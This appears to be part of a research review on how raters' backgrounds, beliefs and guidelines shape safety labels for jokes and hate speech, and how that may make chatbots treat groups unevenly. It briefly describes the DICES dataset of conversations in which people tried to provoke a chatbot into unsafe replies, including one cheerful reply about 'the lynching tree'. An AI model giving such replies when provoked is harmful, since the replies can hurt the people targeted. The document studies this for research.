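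In a second experiment, with 164 students and 12 jokes, those who recalled having power again thought the jokes funnier and less inappropriate, but there was no overall effect on offensiveness. The researchers report that these students found the disability jokes less offensive to disabled people, but they print the two averages, 4.94 and 4.39, in the order that would mean the opposite. The order is probably a mistake, since the same students rated the disability jokes clearly less inappropriate. The writing task had only a small effect on how powerful the students felt. Neither experiment included inoffensive jokes, so feeling powerful might make any joke seem funnier.

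Raters who are paid by the task, and whose clients can reject their work, may be more like the powerless students than the powerful ones. If so, raters would tend to be somewhat stricter than people in more secure jobs. In the first experiment, the effect was about the same for all three kinds of joke, so this strictness would raise refusals in general more than it would widen the difference between groups.

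Belonging to the target group matters more directly. In *Just kidding?*, a 2025 online experiment with 265 people, Guvensoy, Kaplan and colleagues measured identity threat, the feeling that something devalues a group one belongs to. Some of the jokes relied on traditional gender roles, and others reversed them, with caring men and independent women. Jokes about women produced more threat than jokes about men. Women felt more threatened than men did, especially by jokes about women that relied on traditional roles. The team did not register its predictions in advance, so the finer distinctions need to be replicated.

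If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that people respond only to the power of the group a joke names. Both kinds of joke were about women, but women were more bothered by those that repeated an old stereotype. That fits better with the idea that people judge jokes by expected harm.

Context can also change how people judge a joke. Olah, O'Dea and Saucier (2025), in *Yo mama so fat we had to run TWO studies*, found that students judged jokes about the listener's mother more harshly when a stranger told them than when a friend did. Emma Thomas, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes experiments in which people watched a clip containing a joke that stereotyped gay people, along with comments from other users who found it either funny or offensive. Participants tended to join in with the reaction they saw. A rater comparing two chatbot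 answers usually has neither a friend telling the joke nor other people's reactions as a guide, and may rely on the developer's instructions instead.

### Feelings about the particular target

Some people who defend an insulting remark may do so because they dislike its target. Psychologists White and Crandall tested this with racist speech, according to the University of Kansas' *Research shows prejudice, not principle, often underpins 'free-speech defense' of racist language* (2017). More prejudiced people were more likely to defend racist speech as free expression. But prejudice scores did not predict whether people would defend the same speech aimed at police, or rude remarks about a coffee shop's customers. A general commitment to free speech would have led them to defend those remarks too.

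Roussos and Dovidio (2018), in *Hate Speech Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, studied racially motivated threats of violence, which are much more serious than jokes. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, report that when the target was Black, people with more anti-Black prejudice were more inclined to see the act as free speech and less inclined to see it as a hate crime. People low in prejudice thought the act less protected by free speech, and more of a hate crime, when the target was Black than when the target was White.

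The low-prejudice group's judgments are consistent with a concern about either power or expected harm, and neither requires hostility towards White people. The pattern may not carry over from threats to jokes, because a threat frightens whoever receives it, while people may hardly notice a mild joke.

For the thesis *Why disparagement humor is funny*, Rice showed people memes mocking either President Joe Biden or Floridians, and varied what the thesis calls their "punch potential". Rice expected high punch potential to make a meme funnier to people who disliked the target and less funny to people who liked it, but it had no significant effect on amusement or offence. People who disliked Biden did find the memes about him funnier, and people who liked him found them more offensive.

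Rice suggests that the null result may be due to how the experiment varied punch potential. The targets were also a president and the residents of a state, neither of which is a marginalised group, so the result provides little evidence about jokes on Muslims or disabled people. It does suggest that with a familiar political target, liking can matter a good deal while people fail to notice a more abstract property of the joke.

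### Consequences for preference labels

If raters resemble these participants, most pools of American raters should protect low-status groups more than high-status ones, whatever their politics. That direction seems fairly dependable because conservatives and liberals rank the groups' vulnerability in the same order, but the size of the difference should depend heavily on who the raters are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters who think society is unfair prefer a refusal in 85% of comparisons when a joke is about a low-status group, and raters who think it is fair do so in 65%. Suppose also that both prefer a refusal 55% of the time when the joke is about a high-status group, as Baltiansky and colleagues' weak result for such jokes would suggest. If four fifths of the pool think society is unfair, the pool prefers a refusal 81% of the time for jokes about low-status groups, 26 percentage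 points more than for jokes about high-status groups. If four fifths think it is fair, the figure is 69% and the difference is 14 points. A developer could test the resulting prediction that replacing the raters should mainly change the labels on jokes about low-status groups.

Jokes about police officers would be a good test of whether raters judge by a group's power or by its vulnerability. Officers have authority, so a rater who accepts punching up should accept jokes about them. But conservatives tend to see state troopers as more vulnerable than liberals do. If conservative raters reject jokes about the police more often than liberal raters do, and their vulnerability scores account for the difference, then power alone can't explain the raters' judgments.

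## Studies of disagreement among raters

Raters often disagree about whether a text is harmful, but much of this disagreement can't explain why a chatbot refuses jokes about one group and writes them about another. Some raters are stricter than others, and a strict rater pushes a model towards refusing jokes about every group. To make a model treat groups differently, raters would have to judge the same joke differently depending on whom it targets.

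The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. Each row gives the share of insulting jokes that one kind of rater marks as harmful when the jokes differ only in the target group.

| Kind of rater | Jokes about group A | Jokes about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 70% |
| Lenient | 30% | 30% |
| Protects group A | 70% | 30% |
| Protects group B | 30% | 70% |

Strict and lenient raters often disagree, but no mixture of the two produces an asymmetry between target groups. Raters who protect group A produce a gap of 40 percentage points, but the gap disappears if an equal number protect group B. A study therefore has to compare labels across target groups, and preferably across combinations of rater and target. It isn't enough to show, for example, that older raters find more texts harmful than younger raters do.

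### Chatbot conversations and the raters' backgrounds

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studies how safety annotations vary with the rater's background. It uses conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 US raters each judged the chatbot's last answer in all 350 conversations, using 16 questions such as whether the answer could cause serious harm or incite hatred against a group. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters across age and racial groups. They later dropped 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most labelling tasks. A second part covers 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

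An answer counted as unsafe if the rater said yes to any of the questions. Raters in the first part rated answers unsafe 33% of the time and safe just over 60% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. Their statistical model gave every rater and every conversation its own baseline, so that a few strict raters or nasty conversations would not look like a demographic effect. Race alone made no clear difference, except in a leftover category of seven people, whose odds of not calling an answer safe were an estimated 2.6 times those of White raters. Four of the seven were Middle Eastern or North African, two had declined to give their race, and one had chosen "other". Men and women probably differed in their ratings, but the estimated chance that the difference was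 large was only 38%.

Combinations of characteristics mattered more. East Asian women's odds of calling an answer unsafe were roughly half those of White men, while South Asian women were stricter than White raters of either sex. Age also had a clear effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Older raters gave fewer safe ratings according to the main text, but fewer unsafe ratings according to a caption.

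These are mostly differences in strictness, so they don't bear directly on group asymmetry. In one more relevant conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to the subject. That is plausible, but they picked the example from 350 conversations, and with groups this small, a few of the 350 would show a gap as wide by chance. The dataset also has no matching conversation about violence against a different group. About 22% of the conversations in its first part were on racial topics, but none is paired with a version in which only the target group changes.

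### How to read agreement figures

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with a coefficient that discounts agreement by luck. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of posts as hateful, choosing at random. They will both say "hateful" for 1% of posts and both say "not hateful" for 81%, so they agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

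If the two raters actually agree on 86% of posts, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and graded scales.

By these measures, agreement on harm is low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the 350 DICES conversations, 0.27 for a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.29 for ratings of offensiveness. Agreement on politeness was higher, at 0.44. Professional moderators also disagree. Sang and Stanton cite a kappa of 0.46 for comments that two moderators had both labelled.

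Low agreement coefficients can make labels look more chaotic than they are. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) reports two coefficients for 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Fleiss' kappa was 0.23, but a version that adjusts for how rare one label is was 0.67, which for a yes-or-no label corresponds to raw agreement of about 84%. They differ so much because most of the posts were not hateful, so raters would agree often by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

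If Black raters disagree with one another nearly as much as they disagree with White raters, their average rating is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks. This usually seems to be the case. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined DICES and two other datasets. Overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. No single characteristic, such as race or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text, or more than 1.7% in DICES.

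When a group is small, disagreement within it also makes its average uncertain. With 23 Black raters split 70 to 30 over the lynching answer, the majority's share among Black raters in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Which group agrees most internally depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found the highest agreement among Latino raters on a chance-corrected measure, but among White raters when they measured the share choosing the most popular answer.

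Small group differences may still be harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that averaging n labels divides the random part of their variance by n but leaves any systematic difference unchanged. A single yes-or-no label on a text that divides raters evenly has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which would hide a 3-point tilt. The average of 2,500 such labels has a standard deviation of only 1 point, so the tilt becomes detectable. Fitting a reward model to thousands of labels has a similar averaging effect, so the model could learn a tilt that nobody would notice in an individual rater. Ali and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training models on labels from different groups of US and German raters.

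### Beliefs matter more than race

A rater's opinions may reveal more about their ratings than their demographic category does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five used African American English without being hostile to anyone, and five contained ordinary swearing. One hostile post was a joke in which a white traveller to Africa claims to have nothing to fear from AIDS. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including a scale for racist beliefs that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

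| Rater's belief | Correlation with offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts | Correlation with racism ratings of the same posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Race mattered much less. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White participants rated them 3.59, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. A developer who balances a rater pool by race alone would therefore leave most of this variation uncontrolled.

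In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post, a setup closer to how companies label data. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist, but the effects were weaker. The researchers had shortened each belief scale to a single question, which would itself weaken the correlations.

Participants who were more conservative or scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less toxic, but they rated harmless posts in African American English as more toxic. General leniency doesn't fully explain this, because a lenient rater would have rated both kinds of post as less toxic. Both tendencies disadvantage Black people, since these raters are more likely to tolerate insults against them and to judge their dialect toxic. The pattern also seems to extend to software. For anti-Black posts, scores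 from PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, matched the ratings of participants with more racist beliefs better than those of participants with less racist beliefs.

The study found that raters' beliefs about Black people correlate with how they judge insults to Black people. It included no posts hostile to White people, so it doesn't show whether raters who are strict about anti-Black posts are equally strict about anti-White ones.

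### Crossing the rater's group with the target's

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) also analyzes the groups that posts target. It uses a public corpus of 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, with 135,556 labels from 8,472 US raters. Each label marks a post as hate, not hate or "maybe". The corpus records which groups each post was about and the raters' self-reported age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and politics.

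The method compares raters who have some characteristic with raters who lack it, on the same posts. To study Muslim raters and posts about women, for example, one takes every post about women that a Muslim rater labelled and pairs that label with each label from a non-Muslim. The two labels in a pair may agree, or the first rater may be harsher or milder than the second. Two numbers summarise the pairs:

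intensity = (harsher − milder) / (harsher + milder)

prevalence = (harsher + milder) / all pairs

Suppose the labels agree in 150 of 200 pairs, the first group is harsher in 35, and it is milder in 15. Intensity is (35 − 15)/50, or 0.40, and prevalence is 50/200, or 0.25. Both numbers matter because one group could be harsher in every disagreement (an intensity of 1) even if the groups rarely disagree.

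Giorgi and colleagues first looked for in-group sensitivity, meaning that raters are harsher about hate aimed at their own group. For 16 of 29 characteristics, raters who shared the target's characteristic labelled differently from raters who didn't, more harshly in 10 cases and more mildly in 6. The intensity was mostly no more than 0.25 in either direction, so even the harsher groups usually gave the stricter label in at most five of every eight disagreements. In-group sensitivity therefore exists but is weak and far from universal. Transgender, elderly and Mormon raters differed more from other raters when they judged hate against their own groups. However, the corpus has only 60 Mormon raters, and the significance test treats all labels as independent although each rater supplied about 17.

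Next the researchers tested every combination of rater and target, and 900 of the 1,950 combinations (46%) showed a significant difference. Some results fit the idea that raters hold back from protecting dominant groups. Non-binary raters were milder than others about hate aimed at straight people, though there were only 59 of them. Other results fit neither that idea nor in-group sensitivity. Men were much harsher than other raters about posts targeting gay people, giving the stricter label in 87% of disagreements (an intensity of 0.74). Young adults and atheists were milder about hate against people with impaired sight or hearing, who are not a powerful group. Younger raters were milder about most targets, so general leniency may partly explain their results.

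The 46% and the results of *Who and What?* (2026) can both be right, though they seem hard to reconcile. The paper analyzes what predicts variation in labels in the same hate speech corpus and a second dataset. No rater characteristic remained a predictor on its own in either dataset, and 11 of the 15 effects that did remain in the hate speech corpus were features of the text, such as ethnic slurs. With so many labels, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to help predict how a rater will label a text. A characteristic's effects can also cancel out when it is considered alone. For example, older raters gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

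The comparison by Giorgi and colleagues shows how one set of raters differs from another on the same posts, but not whether raters as a whole are stricter about insults to Black people than about insults to White people. If raters marked more of the posts about Black people as hateful, those posts might have been worse. The researchers conclude that raters are especially sensitive to offences involving disability and sexual orientation, and underestimate hate against migrant workers and transgender people. But they had no matched posts or independent standard of what counts as hate, so this conclusion is much less secure than their comparisons between raters.

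### Raters who think well of a group

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that untrained raters gave fewer hate labels to insults to groups they saw as less capable, the opposite of what one might expect if raters protect the weak. The researchers recruited 1,228 Americans and kept the 857 who passed their quality checks, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence on eight-point scales. The researchers combined the first three ratings into a warmth score and used intelligence to measure competence. Participants then read a definition of hate speech and labelled 56 Gab posts, seven about each group. Trained raters had disagreed about every one of these posts.

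Participants put 3% more hate labels on posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave it. Over the full scale, the increase is about 23%, or roughly one extra label for someone who would otherwise mark four of the seven posts. Each extra point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth had no significant effect on either measure. The researchers suggest that people tend to ignore groups they consider incompetent, and so overlook insults to them.

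This is evidence against the simple explanation that people protect whoever seems least able to cope, but it is weaker evidence about power. The eight groups were women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people, all frequent targets on Gab. Men, White people and Christians were not included. Someone who calls the typical Muslim unintelligent is probably expressing dislike of Muslims, not estimating their social power. If so, the result resembles the one from Sap and colleagues, because raters who think badly of a group find insults to it less hateful. Perceived vulnerability could still matter, since a rater can consider a group both intelligent and easy to harm.

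Trained raters showed a different pattern in a second study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which analysed the full Gab dataset, labelled by 18 trained research assistants. The researchers had no record of these raters' own stereotypes, so they estimated society's stereotypes from how close group names are to words for warmth and competence in a statistical map of English. The raters were less likely to label a post as hate if it mentioned a group more closely associated with competence. The researchers think trained raters watch for the usual victims of hate speech, while untrained raters favour groups they respect.

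If so, training could reverse a rater's bias, and the instructions would matter at least as much as the rater's personal views. But the two studies also used different kinds of posts. The first compared people's answers on a fixed set of seven posts per group, whereas the second compared whatever Gab users had written about each group. Gab users may have written nastier things about some groups than others, in which case accurate raters would produce the same result.

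A third study trained a classifier on the labels. It wrongly flagged harmless posts and missed hateful ones more often when the posts concerned groups associated with coldness or incompetence. Among posts that most raters had judged not hateful, it flagged an average of 58% of those mentioning a given group, but 100% of those mentioning bisexual people and 3% of those mentioning Buddhists. This fits the idea that a model links some group names with harm. The classifier performed poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of only 48%, so these rates don't show how current chatbots behave.

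### AI raters and jokes

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and some researchers ask the model to answer as a particular kind of person would. Giorgi and colleagues tested this with Solar, an open model with about 11 billion parameters. For each of the 136,000 labels in their corpus, they gave Solar the human rater's characteristics and asked it to label the same post. Solar's labels showed a significant difference in 65 of the 1,950 combinations of rater and target (3.3%), compared with 46% for the human labels. In the 36 combinations where both showed a difference, Solar's intensities were essentially unrelated to the humans' (a correlation of −0.1).

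Some of the differences Solar did show were extreme. It marked less hate against men when told to answer as a straight person (intensity −0.91) and more when told to answer as a gay person (0.89). These look like caricatures of what such raters might think.

Solar is small and old, and larger models imitate people better. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answer questions in 20 datasets. A score of 0 meant guessing that every answer was equally popular, and 100 meant a perfect prediction. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Models had the most trouble predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree, but worsened them where people are divided. Scores rose steadily with model size, and all of these models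 are well behind those of late 2026, so current models may do better. A developer who replaces a divided pool of human raters with one AI rater would still lose much of the disagreement, and could introduce the model's own consistent bias.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, varying the identities of both a joke's listener and its target. The models judged a joke more harshly when the listener and target were of the same race, but were often more accepting when the two matched in sex or wealth. The closest human evidence, an online experiment by Guvensoy and colleagues, covered only jokes about women and men, and it measured threat rather than whether people would label a joke as harmful. The best evidence on rater and target identity together therefore comes from hate speech, which is usually blunter than a joke and leaves less room to argue about whom it mocks.

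### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Before training on safety annotations, developers often reduce several raters' labels to one by majority vote. This can erase a view that many people hold. If three of five raters call a joke harmless and two call it harmful, the final label is "harmless", as if all five had agreed. If the same two people lose the vote on every joke of that kind, the training data contain no sign that anyone objected.

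The lynching conversation shows how much can depend on who is on the panel. The table assumes that raters judge independently and that each Black or White rater is as likely to call the answer unsafe as DICES found for that group.

| Panel of five | Average chance that a rater says "unsafe" | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Five White raters | 36% | 25% |
| Four White raters, one Black rater | 43% | 36% |
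| Five Black raters | 70% | 84% |

Voting pushes the result further towards the panel's more common view. The gap between the all-White and all-Black panels grows from 34 to 59 percentage points. One Black rater among four White ones shifts the outcome a little, but the panel still calls the answer safe nearly two-thirds of the time.

Majority voting can widen a gap in how raters treat two groups. If 60% of raters object to a joke about group A and 40% object to the same joke about group B, panels of five will mark the group A joke as harmful 68% of the time and the group B joke 32% of the time. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 36 before any model is trained.

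If a developer keeps every label, or sends each comparison to only one rater, the reward model learns from the overall proportions, so the minority still has some influence on the score. But the average doesn't show who objected. If 60% of raters objected to a joke, nearly all raters may have found it borderline, or one group may have objected unanimously while another saw no problem.

Whether a developer uses expert or crowd labels can matter more than the mix of raters in the crowd. In DICES, a safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a panel of experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in 4% the labels were reversed. Aroyo and colleagues do not break these disagreements down by target group, so it is unclear whether the experts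 were stricter about some groups than others.

### A label does not give the rater's reason

Even if a future study found that raters reject a joke about Muslims but accept the same joke about Christians, their labels would not show whether they were judging by the groups' power, the expected harm or the instructions they were given.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide the causes of disagreement into mistakes, unclear rules and differences in values. Mistakes call for better quality control, unclear rules for clearer wording, and differences in values for a decision about whose values to follow. A majority vote treats all three as noise. To tell the causes apart, the researchers fit a simple model to each rater's past labels. The model checks a text for 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and learns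 which ones lead that rater to label it "unsafe". In tests on AI raters, the method predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly. A model of this kind could show that a rater objects more often when a text mentions Muslims, but not why.

Asking raters to explain their ratings helps a little. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, collected 5,372 comments from people judging the safety of AI-generated images. One rater wrote "maybe africans will get offended" about a set of pictures that showed only Black people. That rater was predicting someone else's reaction, as a person judging by expected harm would. The 637 raters also scored each image for how harmful they found it and how harmful others would find it, and on average they gave the higher score for others. If preference raters behave similarly, their labels depend partly on what they imagine other groups feel,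 and they may be wrong about that.

Raters' explanations are limited as evidence, however. Raters commented on only 16.8% of the images they judged, and a third never commented. Oesterling and colleagues also note that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may make up a justification afterwards.

Specific questions might work better than open comments. Sang and Stanton drew up 39 statements for raters to judge, including whether a post describes other people as inferior and whether it causes its target distress. Researchers could do the same for jokes by showing each rater one joke with different target groups, then asking how powerful and how easily harmed the rater thinks each group is. The answers would show which beliefs go with the labels, but not which ones cause them. To find the cause, researchers would have to change a belief and see whether the labels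 change too, as Womick and colleagues did when they had people write about a chief executive's vulnerabilities.

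## What written rules tell raters and models about dominant groups

A rater who rejects a joke about Muslims but accepts the same joke about Christians may just be following instructions. Some instructions tell raters not to count attacks on dominant groups as hateful, some give every group the same protection, and many don't address the question. The most detailed public examples come from hate speech datasets, which researchers use to train software that flags abusive posts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules for their chatbots, and those rules can affect answers that no rater sees.

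### Three options for dominant groups

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone who defines hate speech should settle five things: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups are among them, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text must refer to the group, and what effects it could have. It calls a group dominant if institutions generally favour it and its members are privileged and free of stigma, even if they don't notice.

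The dominance criterion has three options. A definition can exclude dominant groups, so that no remark about men counts as hate speech. It can include them on the same terms as everyone else. Or it can include them under stricter conditions, so that raters might ignore insults to men but still count a call to attack them. The researchers don't recommend one option for every purpose. They argue that hateful remarks can do far more damage to groups without power, but they also point out that some laws, such as Dutch law, don't make this distinction.

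Hate speech datasets differ in whether their definitions cover dominant groups. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) quotes the definitions behind six popular datasets. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, which Bertie Vidgen and others released in 2021, excludes dominant groups. Its raters received a list of 29 identities to focus on, including women, Black people and Muslims, and the instructions put men, White people and heterosexuals out of scope. An older collection of 16,914 tweets by Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy also largely leaves out dominant groups, but less explicitly. Most of its criteria mention only minorities. For example, a tweet counts as offensive if it criticises a minority without a well-founded argument, but there is no matching criterion for majorities.

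The Measuring Hate Speech corpus includes dominant groups on equal terms with other groups. Giorgi and colleagues used its 39,565 posts to compare raters with different backgrounds. The corpus's designers started from the characteristics that US hate crime law protects, such as race and religion, and deliberately included powerful groups with no history of discrimination in the United States. Another dataset, HateXplain, lists Caucasians, Christians, men and heterosexuals among its possible targets.

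None of the 20 English datasets in the 2022 overview uses the stricter-conditions option. Four are limited to marginalised groups, HateXplain explicitly is not, and the other 15 don't mention dominance. The nearest real case comes from Facebook. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 Washington Post report that the company would police anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than comments against White people.

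For jokes, the stricter option would often have the same effect as excluding dominant groups from protection. Few jokes call for violence, so if a rule prohibits only calls for violence against a dominant group, it will allow nearly every joke about that group.

### Guidelines that leave the choice to raters

Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guideline, and Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues build on this distinction. Open-ended guidelines (Röttger's word is "descriptive") invite raters to apply their own views, and disagreement is welcome because the aim is to learn what people think. Prescriptive guidelines require every rater to apply one standard, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the rule was unclear.

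A prescriptive guideline that excludes dominant groups creates a hierarchy that anyone can read and object to. Under an open-ended guideline, raters may apply the same hierarchy even though it is unwritten. Suppose all the raters agree that a joke is nasty enough to count as hateful, but half of them privately believe dominant groups cannot be victims of hate speech. The table shows how they would label the joke under each kind of guideline.

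| Guideline | Joke about a marginalised group: raters who say "hateful" | Same joke about a dominant group: raters who say "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive, all groups included | 100% | 100% |
| Prescriptive, dominant groups excluded | 100% | 0% |
| Open-ended | 100% | 50% |

None of these raters is in doubt about the joke, but they disagree about a rule that nobody asked them to state. A developer who sees only the labels would probably misread the even split as a sign that the joke is borderline.

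Many datasets are open-ended by accident. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues note that most are built to train software that must give one answer, which calls for a prescriptive guideline, but that many define their terms too vaguely for raters to label consistently. One widely used dataset of tweets never specifies which groups can be targets. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is similarly open-ended, because its raters had no definition of harm.

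Researchers often don't describe their raters, which makes an unwritten hierarchy harder to spot. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. For 78 of them, the creators reported nothing about the raters' demographics. Across all 135, creators reported age for 33 datasets, gender for 33, and political leanings for only three. The lack of political data matters because Sap and colleagues found that beliefs and politics predict ratings of anti-Black posts much better than race does. The creators of 23 datasets also gave no definition of hate speech.

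The survey also found that researchers settled disagreements between raters by majority vote in 48 datasets, brought in extra raters in 27 and held meetings in eight. In nine datasets, they threw out the disputed items. Wang, Caines and Hutchings argue that a single final label makes sense under a prescriptive guideline but defeats the purpose of an open-ended one, and that discarding disputed items removes the hard cases.

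In the example above, a majority vote of five raters would label the joke about the dominant group "hateful" half the time, more or less at random. If the researchers kept only unanimous items, they would keep every joke about the marginalised group but only about 6% of those about the dominant group. The training data would then contain almost no jokes about dominant groups, so a model's treatment of them would depend on what it learned from other examples.

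### Whether models learn the written rule

Even a clear rule may have little effect on the trained model. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens trained two small language models on each of their six datasets, then tested them on HateCheck, a collection of simple made-up examples. HateCheck originally had no attacks on dominant groups, so they added some on men and White people. The table covers the four datasets whose definitions make clear whether dominant groups count as targets.

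| Dataset | Dominant groups in the written definition | What the trained models did |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Excluded | Flagged attacks on White people, but not on men |
| Talat and Hovy's tweets | Excluded | Did not flag attacks on dominant groups, but missed much racism and sexism too |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Included | Missed many attacks on dominant groups, and on others |
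| HateXplain | Included | Missed most kinds of hate, whatever the target |

The models trained on Vidgen's dataset are the most informative because they otherwise followed their definition well. The researchers searched the training texts for the word "white" and found it in 746 texts labelled as hate and 394 labelled as not hate. Many of these texts expressed White superiority. The models seem to have learned that "white" is a sign of hate, without learning who was attacking whom. If so, they protected White people by accident, contrary to the written rule. A keyword search can't prove this, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model may react to a group's name alone.

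The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has the opposite rule, but its raters may not have applied it evenly. One post calling men trash was labelled "hate", but two others were not. Still, raters marked 23% of the training posts that mention men as hate (120 of 528), compared with 26% for the whole corpus, which does not suggest great leniency. Yoder and colleagues report that raters of this corpus judged hate against dominant groups less severe, on average, than hate against marginalised groups, but the posts against dominant groups may have been milder.

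These models had little more than 100 million parameters, and a modern chatbot would interpret "white" in context much better. Researchers can't infer from a dataset's guidelines how a model trained on it will treat men or White people, so they have to test the model.

### Whether hate against powerful groups sounds different

A model could learn a hierarchy more easily if insults against powerful groups used different language from insults against marginalised ones. Some theorists argue that hate speech against powerful groups is fundamentally different because it doesn't evoke a history of violence and oppression. Yoder and colleagues tested whether software can detect such a difference. They combined posts from four datasets and sorted them by target, counting white people, Christians and men as dominant. They then trained a classifier on hate against some targets and measured how well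 it recognised hate against others.

Classifiers transferred poorly from one identity to another. The F1 score often fell from over 70 (out of 100) on the identity used in training to less than 40 on a different one. Classifiers trained on hate about race or religion did badly on hate about gender and sexuality, with scores sometimes falling by almost half. Whether the targeted group was dominant or marginalised mattered less than the kind of identity. Classifiers trained on hate against marginalised groups still worked fairly well on hate against dominant groups, but scores fell more when classifiers trained on hate against dominant groups were tested on hate against marginalised ones.

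The researchers also removed hate against dominant groups from seven datasets to see whether the remaining examples would be easier to learn. Detection improved significantly in two of the seven. But removing hate against a comparison set of similarly common non-dominant groups also improved detection in two, and worsened it in one. So there was no consistent sign that hate against dominant groups uses a different kind of language that makes detection harder.

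This result is limited because the experiment used only posts that raters had already marked as hateful. If raters let milder insults to men or Christians pass, only the most blatant ones would have entered the data, and blatant insults may sound alike whoever the target is. The dominant groups also had fewer training examples, about 8,000 compared with 169,000.

If reward models behave like these classifiers, a model that learns to penalise insults to Muslims should also become somewhat stricter about insults to Christians, because both concern religion. Something would have to counteract that effect for the model to refuse a joke about Muslims but write one about Christians. It could be labels that treat the two religions differently, a difference in the pretraining text, or a rule that names the groups. Yoder and colleagues think that judging hate against marginalised groups as more serious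 depends more on what people know about power in their society than on wording.

They also found that much of the hate against dominant groups targets weaker people within those groups. The words most typical of hate against White people included "redneck" and "trash", which mock poor White people, and a slur for White women who have relationships with Black men. A rater told to ignore attacks on White people would have to decide whether an attack on poor White people is an exception. One later summary of Vidgen's rule excludes only attacks based *solely* on being male, White or heterosexual, so an insult to gay men would still count.

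### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's main public rulebook is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, including a rule headed "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups".

The phrase "protected groups" is ambiguous. Anti-discrimination law usually protects characteristics that everybody has, such as race and sex, so White people and men would be protected too. In everyday speech, a protected group often means a minority that needs protection. Datasets have used both meanings. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus started from US law and included dominant groups. HateCheck took its target groups from UK law but included test cases only about non-dominant ones. A rater or model given only the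 heading "protected groups" could reasonably read it either way, so the heading can lead to a hierarchy of groups even though it doesn't state one.

Anthropic addresses majority groups in its system prompts, the text a developer puts before every conversation to guide a finished model. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, describes Claude as "wary of humor or creative content built on stereotypes, including of majority groups". The September prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same sentence, and the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* has a wordier version.

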